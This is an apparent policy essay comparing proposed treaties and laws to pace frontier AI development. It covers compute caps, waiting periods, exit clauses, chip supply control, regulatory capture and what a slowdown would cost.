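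Any two states could bring the compute cap treaty into force, including two without an AI industry. Drafters could instead require the United States and China to ratify first. But strict ratification requirements can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

A law or treaty also needs rules for the months before its start date. If governments announce a training ban a year ahead, developers have a year to train the largest models they can, and under the US–China draft they could keep using them. Training compute is doubling about every six months, so a year's notice might let it reach four times its present level before the ban begins. A temporary freeze from the day of signature would prevent much of this. The text would also have to specify whether developers could finish training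 runs already under way.

The two drafts have different weaknesses in how they handle breaches. The compute cap treaty refers suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In the US–China draft, the same two countries are the first members of the governing council. MIRI describes escalating "protective actions" against any state that moves towards superintelligence, whether or not it belongs to the coalition. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy hardware.

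These escalating penalties could work against a company or a small state, but seizing or destroying data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. If one of those two countries broke the agreement, a more believable penalty would be for the other to resume its own training. The treaty should therefore probably specify how much training the other country could do after a breach, and for how long.

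### How should the limits end?

A treaty that halts large training runs from January 2028 could expire automatically on 31 December 2030. Companies could plan around that date, and no regulator would have to decide whether AI was safe. A government that would never agree to a halt lasting decades might accept one lasting three years. But the halt would end even if researchers still had no reliable way to monitor advanced models.

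Under both draft treaties, the limits would instead last until there is evidence of safety, but nobody can yet describe that evidence precisely enough for a treaty. Members would also have reasons to judge the evidence differently. A state behind in AI could benefit from keeping the limits, while the leading state might be the first to find the evidence convincing.

A fixed first period followed by conditions would avoid part of each problem. The parties would set up a new organisation at the start, and after the fixed period it would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments could sign before agreeing on a definition of safety, and whoever wrote it later would have several more years of research to draw on. Nobody could argue during the first period that the conditions had already been met.

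This seems the best of the three designs, but its success depends heavily on what happens if the organisation fails to agree. If the limits lapse, a member that wants them gone only has to block every proposed condition until the period ends, and if they continue, a member that likes them can keep them for ever in the same way. It might be safer for the limits to stay in force but rise slowly until the members agree on something else.

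Raising the threshold slowly would also limit the surge that could follow a halt. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, developers would restart after three years with about 16 times as much. A threshold that began at 10^24 FLOP and doubled every six months would take a little over three years to return to 10^26, however many chips developers had bought. Better algorithms would still make each permitted run more useful, so inspectors and safety researchers would need to check the results of those runs before each increase.

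An exit clause can let a state leave before a fixed period ends. Under the compute cap treaty, a state decides for itself whether extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and it can leave six months after giving notice. A three-year commitment with that clause would bind a state determined to leave for only six months. The US–China draft makes leaving much harder. A departing state would have to help neutralise its chip sites, and it would remain subject to the protective actions if it then raced for superintelligence. These terms prevent a state from escaping the commitment by withdrawing, but a great power might refuse to sign a treaty it could not leave with its computing intact.

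### Amodei's proposals for a law

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a September essay in which Amodei first asked frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He acknowledged that companies would find some forms of coordination legally difficult without government support.

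In November he set out five principles for an American law that would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents
- submit models to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- admit embedded evaluators
- wait before using a much more capable model to advance the next one
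- slow the development of the most powerful models.

Diario TI reports that regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. This goes further than rules that cover only the models customers can buy.

For the last principle, Amodei considers two methods, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The law could limit the compute that companies devote to making models more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability unless their safety measures had improved to match. He prefers capability thresholds and would leave their values, which the essay doesn't give, to a qualified agency.

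His preferred method would not be a dated commitment, because a capability threshold applies whenever a developer reaches it and stops applying when the agency is satisfied. A compute limit, by contrast, can take effect on a stated date. But a law can also combine a capability threshold with fixed dates. AI Futures Project defines "pacing" as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. A law in that form could ban models above a certain level until 1 January 2029, and then allow them only with the required safeguards.

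The waiting period is the plan's most precise part. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt, as it is from Anthropic's own wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei saying that such periods would prevent self-improvement "from accelerating out of control". He compares them to the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

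A simple model shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use. If they always have to use one that is w months old, growth settles at a rate g:

g = r × e^(−g × w)

Here r is the monthly growth rate without a wait. The table gives the resulting doubling times, with Anthropic's 14 days for comparison.

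| Wait | If capability would otherwise double every 4 months | If it would otherwise double every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |

A 90-day wait lengthens the slower doubling time by less than half but more than doubles the faster one, so it slows AI most when AI is improving itself fastest. These figures are illustrative, and they overstate the present effect because people still do part of the research.

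A developer might also avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none large enough to count as "much more capable". The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait, instead of with the previous version.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity and other tests, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

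Altman and Brockman argue for limits on the grounds that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei's plan does not depend on this argument. On this view, successful alignment research would not be enough to lift every limit, but the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people themselves became more capable.

OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people includes no date or enforcer. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that passed it. The proposal relies on standards agreed between developers, while Amodei wants a law. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced by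 NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI is less opposed to regulation than this might suggest. In September Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said the government would have to help with international coordination, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. The November statement also contains a good argument for binding rules. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A shared standard without enforcement would leave it with much the same problem.

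### Where governments stand

The American government has not adopted any of these plans. UA.News reports that President Donald Trump was sceptical of the September calls to slow down. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, with an exchange due by November 2026. Talks could help the two governments agree on definitions and warn each other of accidents, but they don't oblige either side to reduce anything.

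Congress may become more receptive. Democrats take control of it in January 2027, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban needs no end date or conditions for lifting it, but it must define superintelligence in a way that a court can apply before any such system exists, and developers would dispute the definition.

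Some people also support preparing limits without imposing them yet. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are unsure that the danger is as great as the signatories believe, but they recommend "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if the fears proved overblown. Verification research fits that description well, because it takes years and doesn't limit anyone's AI in the meantime.

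### States outside the agreement

Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives the common objection that a pause could not last because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind the other. Scher and colleagues accept that restraint by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

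MIRI proposes controlling the supply of chips, which depends on a handful of companies. One of them, the Dutch firm ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition that included China, the United States and its allies could keep new chips from everyone else. The chips that outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

The coalition would offer members access to its computing centres and help poorer states pay for monitoring. It would ban imports of AI services from non-member states. To stop researchers from taking their skills to those states, members would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere. They would pay former AI developers to do safer research and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

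MIRI points to sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. These are not very reassuring, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and MIRI believes a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. The argument from chips is more persuasive, because no country can easily replace the whole supply chain. But it works only if China joins and dangerous training still needs many chips.

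### Do the rules favour the companies already ahead?

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil. He argues that Amodei's rules would let the leading companies write the law and keep competitors out, since only they can afford large legal teams. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve the company it is supposed to restrain.

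The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the September plan was meant to pre-empt government regulation as pressure grew in Congress and the states. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

Amodei's November essay partly answers this. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for these terms. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that companies usually capture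 regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public.

Exempting smaller companies lowers their costs only until they approach the frontier, when they would need evaluators, auditors and permission to train. The US–China draft gives established companies a much bigger advantage, because those that already own models trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep selling them while everyone else would be limited to 10^24 FLOP. A treaty could reduce this advantage by requiring the owners to license their models to competitors on fair terms.

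A law would at least help companies avoid antitrust problems. The Tribune asks whether American antitrust law might obstruct agreements between companies to restrict production. If a statute required all companies to slow down, they would not need such an agreement.

### Who would control the regulator?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can stop a company's training could use that power to punish critics or help a favourite. The danger would be greater in an international body, since its members might include governments that don't answer to voters. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more.

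Fixed dates can restrain a regulator as well as a developer. Amodei would allow an agency to extend the 60- to 90-day wait. The law could limit the agency to one extension of at most 90 days and require it to publish its reasons. Any longer extension would need a vote in Congress, and a company could appeal to a court in the meantime. These rules would make it harder for officials to turn a temporary order into a permanent one, but they could also force a decision before the safety tests were finished.

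### What would people lose?

Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, replies that people could keep using today's chatbots even if developers stopped building more powerful ones. She thinks present models alone could transform science and medicine, because people have barely begun to use them.

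This reply works for the US–China draft and for Amodei's waiting period, but not for the compute cap treaty, which would forbid people to use the strongest existing models. The reply also doesn't help a patient who needs a discovery that only a better model could make. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they accept this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable.

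Someone who puts the risk far lower could reasonably refuse a halt that might last decades but accept a 90-day wait, which delays each benefit by months. The choice also depends on whether researchers would use the time well. A three-year halt with little safety research would delay better models by three years and leave the danger almost unchanged, so a treaty might require its members to fund a stated amount of that research each year while the limits last.
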